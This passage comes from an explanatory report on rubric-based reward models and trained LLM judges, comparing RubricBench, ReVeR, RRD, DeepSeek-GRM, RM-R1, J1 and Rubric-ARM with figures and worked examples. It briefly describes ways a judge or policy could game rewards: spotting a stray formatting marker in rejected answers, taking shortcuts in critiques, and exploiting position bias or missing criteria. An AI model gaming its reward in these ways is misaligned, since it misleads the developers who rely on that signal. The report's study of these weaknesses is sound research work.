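| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Zhang and colleagues report a 27% gap in accuracy between human and model-written rubrics, by which they mean percentage points. Averaged over the seven judges, accuracy was 56.2% with model-written rubrics and 82.6% with human ones, a gap of about 26 points and a relative increase of nearly half. Six of the judges gained between 2 and 7 points from their own rubrics, and DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19.

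The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs, since Zhang and colleagues selected many of the test pairs for having misled AI judges. Safety questions, where the right answer is often a refusal, also widen the gap. Gemini-3-Flash was right on only 25% of the safety pairs with its own criteria, against 91% with human ones. But safety makes up only 7% of the test, and without it the model's gap would still be about 24 points.

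One example shows how a rubric can reverse a verdict. A user asks, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires an answer to identify the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a total over one that asks for the rate. All of the model's criteria assumed that the question could be answered as written.

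Using more computing power to produce rubrics didn't improve accuracy. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and two rounds of revising a rubric lowered it from 46.7% to 45.7%. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with only two criteria picked at random from the human rubric, compared with 58.0% with its own full list.

Zhang and colleagues also compared generated criteria with human ones. A generator using the OpenRubrics method wrote an average of 15.4 criteria per task. These covered 47.5% of the human criteria, but 72.6% of the generated criteria matched nothing the annotators had written. Zhang and colleagues call the second figure a hallucination rate, which is too harsh, because a sensible criterion counts as a hallucination if only one annotator thought of it or if it is more detailed than the human version. The accuracy figures are better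 evidence of a problem, because they measure how well a judge performs when it uses the criteria.

Human-written rubrics don't always beat model-written ones. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared three kinds of rubric for questions that need long, researched answers. It reports that its own automated rubrics won 70% of their matches against the others, while rubrics a model wrote from memory won 40% and human-written ones won 28%. The human rubrics in RubricBench had two authors and a reviewer, and most of its tasks need less specialist reading than these questions. Perhaps people write better criteria than models only when they have enough time and already know the subject.

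### Should the generator see any answers?

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, a later paper by two of the OpenRubrics researchers, argues against deriving criteria from answers because comparing two answers reveals only how they differ. If both sample letters to Amina mention her father, or neither does, comparing them gives no reason to require it. The rubric may then leave out the most important requirement, and a policy that later stops mentioning him loses no reward. A generator that also reads the instruction can still pick up requirements that the user states outright, so the danger is greatest for unstated ones.

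The alternative, a reward model called ReVeR, writes criteria from the instruction alone. Its generator first works out what the user wants, which requirements are binding, what a competent reader would expect, and how an answer could seem relevant but fail. It keeps a criterion only if good answers of quite different kinds could meet it. Each criterion is either a hard rule, which the judge marks 0 or 1, or a principle, which it scores from 0 to 100. The reward is the number of hard rules met plus the average principle score divided by 101. A letter that meets two hard rules and has perfect principle scores therefore gets 2.99, which is less than the 3 given to a letter that meets three hard rules and scores 0 on every principle.

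To train ReVeR, the researchers had a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write a rubric for each prompt and score each of two answers separately. The larger model wasn't shown which answer people preferred. The researchers used that label only to discard examples in which the preferred answer didn't score higher. They kept 30,310 of 41,388 examples and trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B on them, one to write rubrics and one to judge answers.

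This selection brings back a little of the problem it was meant to solve. If both answers meet every requirement in a rubric, they tie and the example is discarded, but ties made up only 5.2% of all examples.

The researchers compared the generators' criteria with RubricBench's human criteria. Rubric-RM is the OpenRubrics reward model, and Rubric-ARM is a later reward model that also learned from contrasts between answers.

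| Generator | Human criteria covered, chat | Own criteria that match, chat | Human criteria covered, instruction-following | Own criteria that match, instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM-8B | 28.9% | 20.3% | 43.8% | 26.4% |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 25.3% | 24.2% | 41.0% | 31.9% |
| ReVeR | 31.1% | 37.5% | 47.2% | 48.3% |

ReVeR's coverage of the human criteria is only 2 to 3 points higher than Rubric-RM's, so missing shared requirements is probably not the main fault of contrast-based criteria. ReVeR improves more by writing fewer criteria that people wouldn't have written. It still misses more than two-thirds of the human criteria for chat.

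ReVeR also chose the preferred answer more often, 68.1% of the time on average over eleven sets of pairs, against 63.9% for Rubric-RM-8B. On RubricBench's chat pairs, it did so only 52.7% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on a set of tests, most of which measure instruction-following, rose from 53.9 to 57.9 after training on preference pairs chosen with ReVeR, and to 55.1 with pairs chosen using Rubric-RM. ReVeR also has a newer base model than Rubric-RM and a judge that can run code, so these gains can't all be due to where its criteria came from.

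### Splitting and filtering criteria

Shen and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about sample answers. They tested judges on 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers from JudgeBench, which covers areas such as mathematics and coding, and on 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers from PPE. The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly.

| Criteria given to the judge | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
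|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Full method (RRD) | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Criteria written from the prompt alone lowered GPT-4o's score on JudgeBench by almost 13 points, to below the 50% expected from guessing. Shen and colleagues attribute this to generic criteria that add noise or distract the judge. Ties may also affect such scores, because a rubric can't choose between two answers that both meet every vague criterion. ReVeR counts a tie as an error, while *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) gives it half credit, so a rubric that always produced ties would score 0% under the first rule and 50% under the second.

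Shen and colleagues' method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), begins with eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model proposes criteria based on the prompt and these answers. If more than two answers meet a criterion, RRD treats it as too broad and has the model replace it with two narrower ones. For example, all eight letters to Amina would probably meet "expresses sympathy", so the model might replace it with "mentions something particular about her father" and "acknowledges that returning to work may be hard".

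Two filters then remove any new criterion that favours an answer from Llama 3 8B, a weak model, over one from GPT-4o, or that largely repeats an existing criterion. The cycle ends once the filters have rejected more than 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, this process increased the average number of criteria per rubric from 7.4 to about 20.

Finally, RRD reduces the weight of criteria that tend to give the same verdicts. It estimates a matrix Σ, which records how the verdicts vary together, and sets the weights to

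$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

where **1** is a list of ones. Suppose three criteria vary equally, the first two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is independent of both. The first two each get a weight of 1/√1.8, or 0.75, and the third gets 1. This only partly corrects the double counting. As the correlation approaches 1, the first two become the same criterion written twice, but together they still get 1.41 times the weight of the third.

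Using these weights instead of equal weights raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% to 73.3%. That is a gain of only about 12 pairs, and chance could account for much of it. The rise on PPE, from 71.2% to 73.7%, is based on far more pairs.

Most of the recovery on JudgeBench came from the sample answers, which raised GPT-4o's score from 42.9% to 66.8%. The rest of the method added 6.5 points. With samples from GPT-4o alone, the full method reached only 62.3%, compared with 72.4% when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them all. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the value of seeing another model's reasoning. But many JudgeBench questions have a correct answer, and a simpler explanation may be that Gemini's samples contain it, so the generator can write criteria that favour it. RRD would then partly be a way of passing on a better model's solutions, which is useful for such questions but not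 for subjective tasks like writing a condolence letter. The gain on PPE, 6.6 points over no rubric, is a better guide to subjective tasks.

The filter that favours GPT-4o over Llama 3 8B is also risky for such tasks. If the weaker model writes shorter letters, the filter could remove a sensible limit on length. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can fail where people prefer brevity or caution, and they recommend turning it off or replacing it there.

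Training with rewards based on RRD's criteria raised Qwen3-4B's score from 77.9% to 82.8% on BiGGen Bench, where a language model grades answers against criteria for each task. Simpler rubrics, written after seeing sample answers, raised it to 79.2%. Shen and colleagues also report that the reward rose by up to 160% during training with RRD, compared with 10–20% for other rubrics. This is weaker evidence, because each policy was scored on its own rubrics and RRD's are designed to be hard to satisfy at first.

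The results of RRD and RubricBench are easier to reconcile than they look. In RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues found that revising a rubric didn't help, but their judges had only the instruction to work from. RRD gives the generator new information at the start and tests each criterion afterwards. RRD's disagreement with ReVeR is more serious. RRD splits any criterion that most of the samples meet, because such a criterion can't separate good answers from each other. But a weak policy may not meet that criterion yet, and needs a reward for learning to. In RRD, Shen and colleagues tell the generator to preserve critical information when it splits a criterion, but they don't test whether the information is preserved.

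Rubric generators seem to write rubrics of about the same length whatever the kind of task, so more criteria don't necessarily mean a better match. Shen and colleagues say that RRD adapts the length of its rubrics to the complexity of the task, but *Rubricon* (2026) compared rubric lengths on four sets of tasks with expert-written rubrics, and RRD's averages stayed between 23.4 and 26.7 criteria. The experts' averages ranged from 7.4 on one set to 30.5 on another. OpenRubrics' averages stayed between 7.9 and 11.8.

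### What a bad criterion looks like

Suppose a generator writes this criterion for the letter to Amina: "The letter is warm, well written and offers appropriate support." This criterion combines three requirements, so a judge has no clear verdict for a letter that meets only two of them. The judge must also decide what counts as "well written" and "appropriate". Nothing in the criterion is specific to Amina, so nearly every condolence letter would pass.

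The part about support can be rewritten in ways that are too strict as well as too vague:

| Criterion | Effect |
|---|---|
| Offers appropriate support | Almost any letter passes, and judges may disagree |
| Offers to cook dinner on Thursday | Fails a letter that offers to take over her shifts |
| Offers at least one specific thing the writer will do | Easy to check, and many different letters can meet it |

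Models write very strict or unnecessary criteria more often than people do. Zhang and colleagues rated several hundred criteria from each for how strict they were and how much the task needed them. Of the model-written criteria, 12.8% were in the strictest category, compared with 7.7% of the human-written ones, and 17.9% were in the least necessary category, compared with 10.1%. For example, when a user asked for code to convert every possible database query from one language to another, a model's rubric required a particular software library that the user hadn't mentioned, but had no criterion for whether the answer said that converting every query is unrealistic.

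"Warm" is harder to rewrite. "Avoids telling Amina how she should feel" covers part of it and is easy to check, but a letter can meet that criterion and still be cold. ReVeR's graded principles let a judge score warmth out of 100, but they leave more to its discretion. Zhang and colleagues concede that their yes-or-no criteria favour what can be verified over nuance, and may not capture quality in highly subjective tasks such as creative writing.

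## How is a judge trained by reinforcement learning?

A criterion such as warmth leaves much of the decision to the judge, so developers train the judge as well. A program can't check whether a condolence letter is good, but if people have already chosen between two letters, it can check whether the judge picks the same one. This check provides a verifiable reward, so developers can train the judge with GRPO. Three designs from 2025 show how this works. The gains so far are large when one of the two answers is wrong, and much smaller when the judge has to predict which of two chatbot answers people will like.

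### One training step

Suppose someone has asked for a letter to Amina, whose father died last week. The training data contain two letters, A and B, and a label recording that people preferred B. A training step then runs as follows:

1. The judge receives the request and both letters, without the label.
2. It writes seven separate judgements, whose criteria, comparisons and verdicts can all differ.
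3. A program reads the verdict at the end of each judgement. B earns +1 and A earns −1. Say five of the seven choose B.
4. GRPO measures each reward against the group. The mean is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.90, so each right judgement gets an advantage of 0.63 and each wrong one gets −1.58.
5. The algorithm makes the tokens of the five right judgements more probable and those of the two wrong ones less probable.

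The label covers only the verdict, but the last step also changes the criteria and the reasons, because they are part of the same text. If judgements tend to end in the right verdict when they include the criterion that a letter mentions Amina's father, the judge learns to write that criterion more often, without anyone having to label the criteria. In all three designs, one model writes both the criteria and the verdict, though other developers train a rubric generator and a separate judge in turn.

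The reward is a weak measure of the judge's reasoning, because a bad argument that reaches the right verdict is rewarded as much as a good one. Lucky guesses are rare on mathematics problems, but a judge that picks one of two responses at random is right half the time. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that multiplying the reward for the verdict by a grade for the reasons improved results on JudgeBench by more than 7%, compared with rewarding the verdict alone.

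The reward is also only as good as the label. People may disagree about the label, and sometimes no person has compared the answers. For the judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), two models wrote the answers and a third model chose between them. Its developers acknowledge that they have not validated the judge against human preferences in Indian languages.

### DeepSeek-GRM: principles, critiques and scores

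*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge called DeepSeek-GRM, built by a different team from the one that built OpenRubrics. The judge reads a request with one or more answers, writes principles for judging them, critiques each answer, and scores each one from 1 to 10.

The researchers first tested whether principles help. On the harder chat questions in RewardBench, GPT-4o was right 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it wrote itself. When the researchers kept only the principles that had led to the right verdict, accuracy rose to 77.8%. Gemma-2-27B, a smaller open model, went from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and 68.0% with the selected ones. The researchers used the test questions' labels to select the principles, so the experiment shows that better principles would help, but not how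 to get them.

Training then had two stages. In the first, a larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judged each training example three times. The researchers discarded judgements that disagreed with the label, along with any example that the model got right all three times, which they considered too easy. They also tried telling the model which answer was best and keeping its judgement if it agreed, but with this hint it sometimes took shortcuts in the critique. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B on about 186,000 of the remaining judgements, mixed with just over a million ordinary instructions.

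The second stage was GRPO on 237,000 examples, with four judgements for each. A judgement earned +1 if it gave the best answer a strictly higher score than every other answer, and −1 otherwise, so a tie counted as a failure. Some examples had a single answer to a question with a known solution, and for these the judge had to give exactly 1 to a correct answer or 0 to a wrong one. The researchers also needed a fairly strong penalty on drift from the starting model, because with weaker penalties the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of question, such as ordinary chat.

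DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9% over four sets of tests. A conventional Bradley–Terry reward model, which the researchers built from the same base model and trained on nearly the same preference data, averaged 68.6%. The breakdown shows where the lead came from:

| Test | Conventional reward model | DeepSeek-GRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, harder chat | 86.2 | 78.3 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 89.8 | 83.8 |
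| RewardBench, safety | 75.7 | 88.0 |
| PPE, human preferences | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| PPE, correct against incorrect answers | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| RMB, helpfulness of paired answers | 83.0 | 80.5 |
| RMB, harmlessness of paired answers | 51.0 | 76.1 |

DeepSeek-GRM beat the conventional model only on safety and did worse on everything else, including the human preferences that matter most for subjective tasks. DeepSeek-GRM's overall lead is also uncertain, because the conventional model's listed RewardBench total is 81.7, while its four category scores average 87.1. Another baseline has exactly the opposite mismatch, so the paper probably swapped two entries. If it swapped the totals, the conventional model's overall average would be 70.0%, slightly above DeepSeek-GRM's.

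### RM-R1: a rubric or a solution

A judge can check the answer to an equation more directly by solving it than by writing a rubric. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a pairwise judge to first classify each request as chat or reasoning. For chat, which includes safety and matters of style, the judge writes weighted criteria, justifies them, and compares the answers, quoting from each. For reasoning, such as mathematics or code, it solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its solution.

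The training data were about 72,000 preference pairs, roughly two-thirds of them reasoning tasks. Chen and colleagues first had to clean the largest source because, in about 30% of it, every rejected answer contained a stray formatting marker that no preferred answer had. A judge could have earned full reward on those pairs by looking for the marker.

They then fine-tuned the judge on just under 9,000 judgements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first versions, but about a quarter reached the wrong verdict, mostly on harder chat questions. The researchers gave each faulty judgement and the correct label to OpenAI's o3, which wrote a new judgement that reached the correct verdict. After that, they trained the judge by reinforcement learning on the remaining 64,000 or so pairs, with seven judgements per pair and a reward of +1 or −1, as in the example of Amina's letters.

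In one RM-R1 example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One answer is a bare list of eleven symptoms, and the other explains seven and recommends seeing a doctor. RM-R1 gives accuracy a weight of 40%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. It prefers the explained list, partly because it considers "vision loss" untypical of the disease. This verdict matches the label, so it would earn full reward in training, even though the objection is doubtful because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and impair sight. A judge that the researchers trained without the 9,000 written judgements chose the bare list, praising its range and organisation.

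The version of RM-R1 built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 81.2% over three benchmarks. The best conventional reward model in the comparison, which has 70 billion parameters, averaged 78.8%, and GPT-4o averaged 77.7%. The conventional model scored higher on RewardBench, with 95.1% against RM-R1's 91.4%. RM-R1's higher average came mainly from RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small errors of content despite differences in style. RM-R1 scored 79.1% on that benchmark, and the conventional model scored 70.9%.

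### J1: pairs with a known worse answer

The third design uses no human labels. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 22,000 training pairs of answers, 17,000 from real requests to chatbots and 5,000 from mathematics problems. For a mathematics problem, the worse answer is one with the wrong result. For an ordinary request, a language model writes an altered version of the request and answers that instead. If the request is for a letter to Amina about her father's death, the altered version might ask for a letter to a colleague who is retiring. That letter may be well written, but it is clearly the worse answer to the original request.

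Such pairs are easy to produce and their labels are rarely wrong, but a judge trained on them probably learns mostly to notice when an answer misses the point. Choosing between two competent condolence letters takes a different skill, because both address Amina's loss.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained judges from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They prompted the judge to write criteria, compare the answers and, where useful, write a reference answer. They used GRPO to compare five judgements per prompt, with a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. The table gives the larger model's accuracy before and after training. On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit constraints, a verdict counted as correct only if the judge was right with the answers in both orders.

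| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| PPE, correct against incorrect answers | 65.7 | 72.9 |
| RewardBench | 85.4 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 69.5 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 52.2 | 69.3 |

J1's RewardBench score is slightly inflated, because the researchers used that benchmark to choose which version of the model to report. The gains are substantial except on human preferences, where J1 improved by only 0.4 points. The smaller model improved more on these, from 56.4% to 60.3%, but still scored well below the untrained larger model. Some errors may be unavoidable, since people disagree about many of these pairs. But the conventional model that DeepSeek-GRM was compared with scored 68.3% on the same pairs, so J1 had room to improve.

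Whitehouse and colleagues say that J1 beats the much larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on tasks without checkable answers, based on the harder chat and safety questions in RewardBench. But DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on PPE's human preferences, at 68.0%.

### When the order of the answers decides the verdict

The order in which a pairwise judge reads two answers can change its verdict, a problem called position bias. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right on 67.4% of JudgeBench pairs with the answers in one order and 42.3% with the same answers swapped. It was right in both orders on only 32.3% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing at random each time.

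Position bias is a serious problem in a reward. If a judge favours whichever letter comes first, the reward for a policy's letter depends partly on where the software happens to place it, and GRPO trains the policy on that reward.

J1's main models saw every training pair in both orders and earned a reward for each order separately, so a judge that always chose the first answer would collect half the available reward. In a variant of the 8B model, Whitehouse and colleagues gave a reward only if the judge was right in both orders, so always choosing the first answer earned nothing. They also trained a pointwise version, which scores each answer from 0 to 10 without seeing the other. It can't have position bias, but it can give both answers the same score. The table shows results for judges with 8 billion parameters on PPE's pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

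| Judge | Right in both orders | Changed its verdict or tied |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, untrained | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Pairwise, trained on one order of each pair | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Pairwise, trained on both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Pairwise, rewarded only if right in both orders | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Pointwise, untrained | 42.9% | 25.1% |
| Pointwise, trained | 53.8% | 9.4% |

Showing the judge both orders made almost no difference. The stricter reward helped considerably and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than 1 point. Using a larger model helps too, but the 70B pairwise judge, which Whitehouse and colleagues trained with the ordinary reward, still changed its verdict on 21.9% of pairs when the order was reversed.

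### Comparing two answers or scoring each alone

Pairwise and pointwise judges are about equally accurate on these pairs, although the measure used in that table makes the pointwise judge look far better. When a pairwise judge changes its verdict after a swap, it is right in one order and wrong in the other. The table counts this as a complete failure, whereas ordinary accuracy gives half credit. Averaged over the two orders, the pairwise 8B judge that trained on both was right 58.8% of the time. If ties also earn half credit, as they would on average if a coin toss settled them, the pointwise judge gets 53.8 plus half of 9.4, or 58.5%. The same calculation for the 70B judges gives 72.6% for pairwise and 71.9% for pointwise. The two kinds of judge fail in different ways, since a pairwise judge can change its verdict after a swap and a pointwise judge can give a tie.

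Comparing answers directly seems to matter more on human preferences. With one score per answer, the pointwise 70B judge was right on only 50.6% of pairs, while the pairwise judge was right on 66.3%. Averaging 32 scores per answer raised the pointwise judge's accuracy to 65.1%, probably largely by breaking ties.

GRPO can use a pointwise judge's scores directly, but the judge's training does little to make the size of a score meaningful. Whitehouse and colleagues trained the pointwise judge on the same preference pairs, with a reward of 1 whenever the better answer got the higher score. Scoring the better answer 7.1 and the other 7.0 therefore earns the same reward as scoring them 9 and 2. When the judge later scores a policy's answers, GRPO may magnify differences that mean very little.

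DeepSeek-GRM has features of both kinds. Liu and colleagues call it pointwise because it gives every answer its own score, but it can read several answers together and compare them before scoring. The order of the answers can therefore affect its scores, and the researchers shuffle them before each judgement when they combine several judgements. Long lists don't seem to reduce its accuracy. It picked the most helpful of several answers 62.3% of the time when all of them were in one prompt, and 62.1% when it compared the best answer with each of the others in turn.

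### Voting over several judgements

A generative judge may reach a different verdict each time it judges the same pair, so developers can sample several judgements and combine them. If each verdict is right 65% of the time, and the errors are independent, a majority of five is right about 76% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.65^{k}\,0.35^{5-k}\approx 0.34+0.31+0.12\approx 0.76$$

The errors are rarely independent, because all five judgements come from the same model, and voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on half the pairs and 40% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 65%. With five votes, it is right on 99% of the easier pairs and 32% of the harder ones, for an average of about 65%, so voting gains almost nothing. With hundreds of votes, it would get nearly all the easier pairs right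 and nearly all the harder ones wrong, and its accuracy would fall towards 50%.

J1's results are consistent with this. Taking the most common of 32 verdicts raised J1-70B's accuracy over all the PPE pairs from 69.6% to 70.4%. If the 32 verdicts had been independent, each with 69.6% accuracy, the most common one would have been right about 99% of the time.

DeepSeek-GRM adds up scores instead of counting verdicts. Eight judgements give each answer a total between 8 and 80, which allows finer distinctions than a single score from 1 to 10. Accuracy is the average over the four sets of tests:

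| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One judgement, drawn at random | 67.9 |
| One judgement, taking the most probable token at every step | 69.9 |
| Sum of 8 judgements | 70.6 |
| Sum of 32 judgements | 71.0 |
| Sum of the best 16 of 32 judgements | 72.8 |

Liu and colleagues report that voting with 32 judgements gains 3.1 points over a single randomly sampled judgement. A developer who wanted only one judgement would take the most probable token each time, and voting gains only 1.1 points over that. Most of the reported improvement therefore makes up for the loss caused by random sampling.

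The last row uses a second reward model, trained to predict whether a judgement reached the right verdict. It discards the half of the judgements it rates lowest before the scores are added. This works better than voting alone because it can correct a mistake that most of the judgements share, if it rates highly the few that avoid it. All these methods multiply the computation needed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that generative judges are already much slower than conventional reward models, which limits their use in reinforcement learning, though running the judgements in parallel keeps the delay small.

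### What reinforcement learning adds

Prompting a strong model to judge is simpler than any of this, and so is fine-tuning it on good judgements. Chen and colleagues added the parts of RM-R1 one at a time to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Training | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
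| Reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| …with rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| …and sorting requests by type | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| …and fine-tuning on written judgements first | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning produced 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained overall, and each of the other parts added less than 1. Chen and colleagues nonetheless conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient. Asking for rubrics raised accuracy on harder chat by 1 point, or about five of the 456 pairs. On ordinary chat, no trained version matched the prompted model.

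Differences this small may be due to chance. Whitehouse and colleagues compared rewards of 1 and 0 with rewards of 1 and −1, which should give exactly the same advantages under GRPO. Yet the 8B judge scored 48.3% with the first rule and 42.0% with the second on FollowBenchEval, and 42.0% and 44.9% on JudgeBench. Unless the software treated something else differently, such as judgements with no readable verdict, these gaps show how much two equivalent training runs can differ. Both benchmarks are small, and on the larger PPE sets the two runs were within 0.3 points of each other.

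Reinforcement learning adds a modest gain over fine-tuning on written judgements. It raised RM-R1's average on three benchmarks from 79.2% to 81.2%, and DeepSeek-GRM's average on four from 68.8% to 69.9%. It can also replace some of that fine-tuning. When Liu and colleagues left out the filtered judgements, reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek-GRM from 66.1% to 68.7%, almost the level reached by fine-tuning on them.

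Written reasoning has a clearer benefit than the choice of training method. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same 32B model on all their data to output only the verdict, and it averaged 77.4%. Fine-tuning it on fewer than 9,000 judgements with reasons gave an average of 79.2%. But on RewardBench alone, the verdict-only model scored higher, at 90.9% against 89.0%.

Longer reasoning doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, on 300 RewardBench questions. It was right on 95.6% of the reasoning questions but only 73.7% of the harder chat questions and 73.3% of the safety questions. It scored 84.9% overall, while the far smaller DeepSeek-GRM scored 86.0% on the full test. During DeepSeek-GRM's reinforcement learning, its judgements grew longer mainly on reasoning questions. They barely grew on chat questions and became slightly shorter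 on safety questions.

The evidence that writing criteria first helps is also mixed. Removing the principles from DeepSeek-GRM lowered its average from 69.9% to 67.5%. GPT-4o scored 78.1% on the harder chat questions with DeepSeek-GRM's principles and 75.9% with its own. J1 did about equally well whether it was prompted to plan the evaluation before carrying it out or simply to think. However, it still wrote criteria with the simpler prompt, because that prompt also mentioned them.

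Comparisons from 2026 mostly favour reasoning. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test with pairs of answers to legal questions in Chinese, found that turning on a model's thinking mode usually improved its accuracy, and that no language was consistently better for the model to think in. Legal questions depend heavily on inference, so this result agrees with the older ones on reasoning tasks and is weaker evidence about taste.

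A judge's accuracy on fixed pairs also doesn't show how well it trains a policy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and used them to train policies. Reasoning judges that generated longer reasoning produced better policies. But the same language model labelled the judges' training pairs and graded the finished policies, so the experiment measures how well each judge transfers that model's preferences to a policy.

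## Can the criteria keep improving during training?

Developers can improve criteria in two ways after a generator has learned to write them. They can train the rubric generator and the judge together on preference pairs, so that the generator learns which criteria lead to correct verdicts. They can also revise the rubric for each task while the policy is training, because a rubric that separates good letters from bad ones at first may stop doing so once the policy has learned to satisfy it. Both approaches have raised scores, mostly by a few points, and both need a source of information that the models in training can't change.

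### Rewarding a rubric for its result

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built Rubric-ARM from two copies of Qwen3-8B. One copy reads a request and writes a rubric. The other reads the request, the rubric and two answers, then goes through the criteria and picks the better answer. Both start by imitating examples from OpenRubrics.

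The next stage is reinforcement learning. Nobody has labelled the right rubric for each request, so Xu and colleagues treat the rubric as a hidden choice. It gets a reward of 1 if it leads the judge to the preferred answer and 0 if it doesn't. For the letter to Amina, the generator writes six rubrics without seeing either letter, and the judge applies each rubric to the same two letters. If four rubrics lead the judge to the preferred letter, the mean reward is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so GRPO gives each of those four an advantage of 0.71 and each of the other two −1.41. The generator then becomes more likely to write criteria like those in the four successful rubrics.

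While the judge trains, the generator stays frozen. For each pair, the judge gets one stored rubric and writes seven judgements. It receives one reward for the right verdict and another for addressing every criterion in the required format. Training alternates between the two models for three rounds, each with new data.

### Why the models take turns

Freezing one model while training the other gives the model being trained a stable target. If both changed at once, the same rubric might earn 1 at one step and 0 at the next because the judge had begun to apply it differently. The judge would also be learning to apply a kind of rubric that the generator was about to stop producing.

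Xu and colleagues train the judge first and defend this order with an argument about variance, meaning how much the estimated best change to a model's parameters varies from sample to sample. Let p(r) be the probability that the judge is right with rubric r. Let $u_r$ be the change that makes the generator more likely to write r, and $u_j$ the change that makes the judge more likely to give the correct verdict. The variances are

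$$V_{\text{judge}} = p(r)\,(1-p(r))\,\|u_j\|^2$$

$$V_{\text{generator}} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(r)(1-p(r))\|u_r\|^2\big] + \text{Var}_r\big(p(r)\,u_r\big)$$

The judge's formula applies to a fixed rubric, so the only noise comes from the judge being right on some attempts and wrong on others. The generator has that noise plus an extra term, because different rubrics update its parameters in different directions.

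Suppose the generator writes two rubrics equally often, and the judge is right 90% of the time with one and 50% with the other. Making one rubric more likely makes the other less likely, so we can write the two changes as +1 and −1. The generator's first term is the average of 0.09 and 0.25, which is 0.17. Its second term is the variance of +0.9 and −0.5, which is 0.49. The two terms add up to 0.66, almost four times the judge's average of 0.17.

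This overstates the problem in practice. The formulas use raw rewards of 1 and 0, whereas GRPO first subtracts the average reward, which is 0.7 here. Subtracting it removes the second term and reduces the generator's variance to 0.17. The theorem also includes the differences between rubrics in the generator's variance but not in the judge's, even though the judge gets a different stored rubric with every pair. And it compares training one model with training the other, so it doesn't show that training both at once is worse.

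The experiment on the order of training is more useful. Over ten tests, Rubric-ARM's average accuracy was 74.8% when the judge was trained first and 72.4% when the generator was. But about 70% of the difference came from a single test of precise instruction-following, where training the generator first lowered accuracy from 41.9% to 24.4%. Training the generator first gave better results on four of the ten tests, including HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences.

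### Scoring one answer at a time

Rubric-ARM compares answers in pairs. *RUBRIC-ARROW* adapts the same alternating method to a judge that scores each answer alone, which needs less compute when used with GRPO. However, yes-or-no verdicts produce many ties.

*RUBRIC-ARROW* replaces each true-or-false verdict with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". Suppose two condolence letters both name the loss and offer specific help. The judge is 98% sure that each letter names the loss, so both get 0.96 on that criterion. It is 95% sure that the first letter offers specific help and 65% sure that the second does, so they get 0.90 and 0.30. With equal weights, the letters score 0.93 and 0.63, whereas true-or-false verdicts would give both a score of 1.

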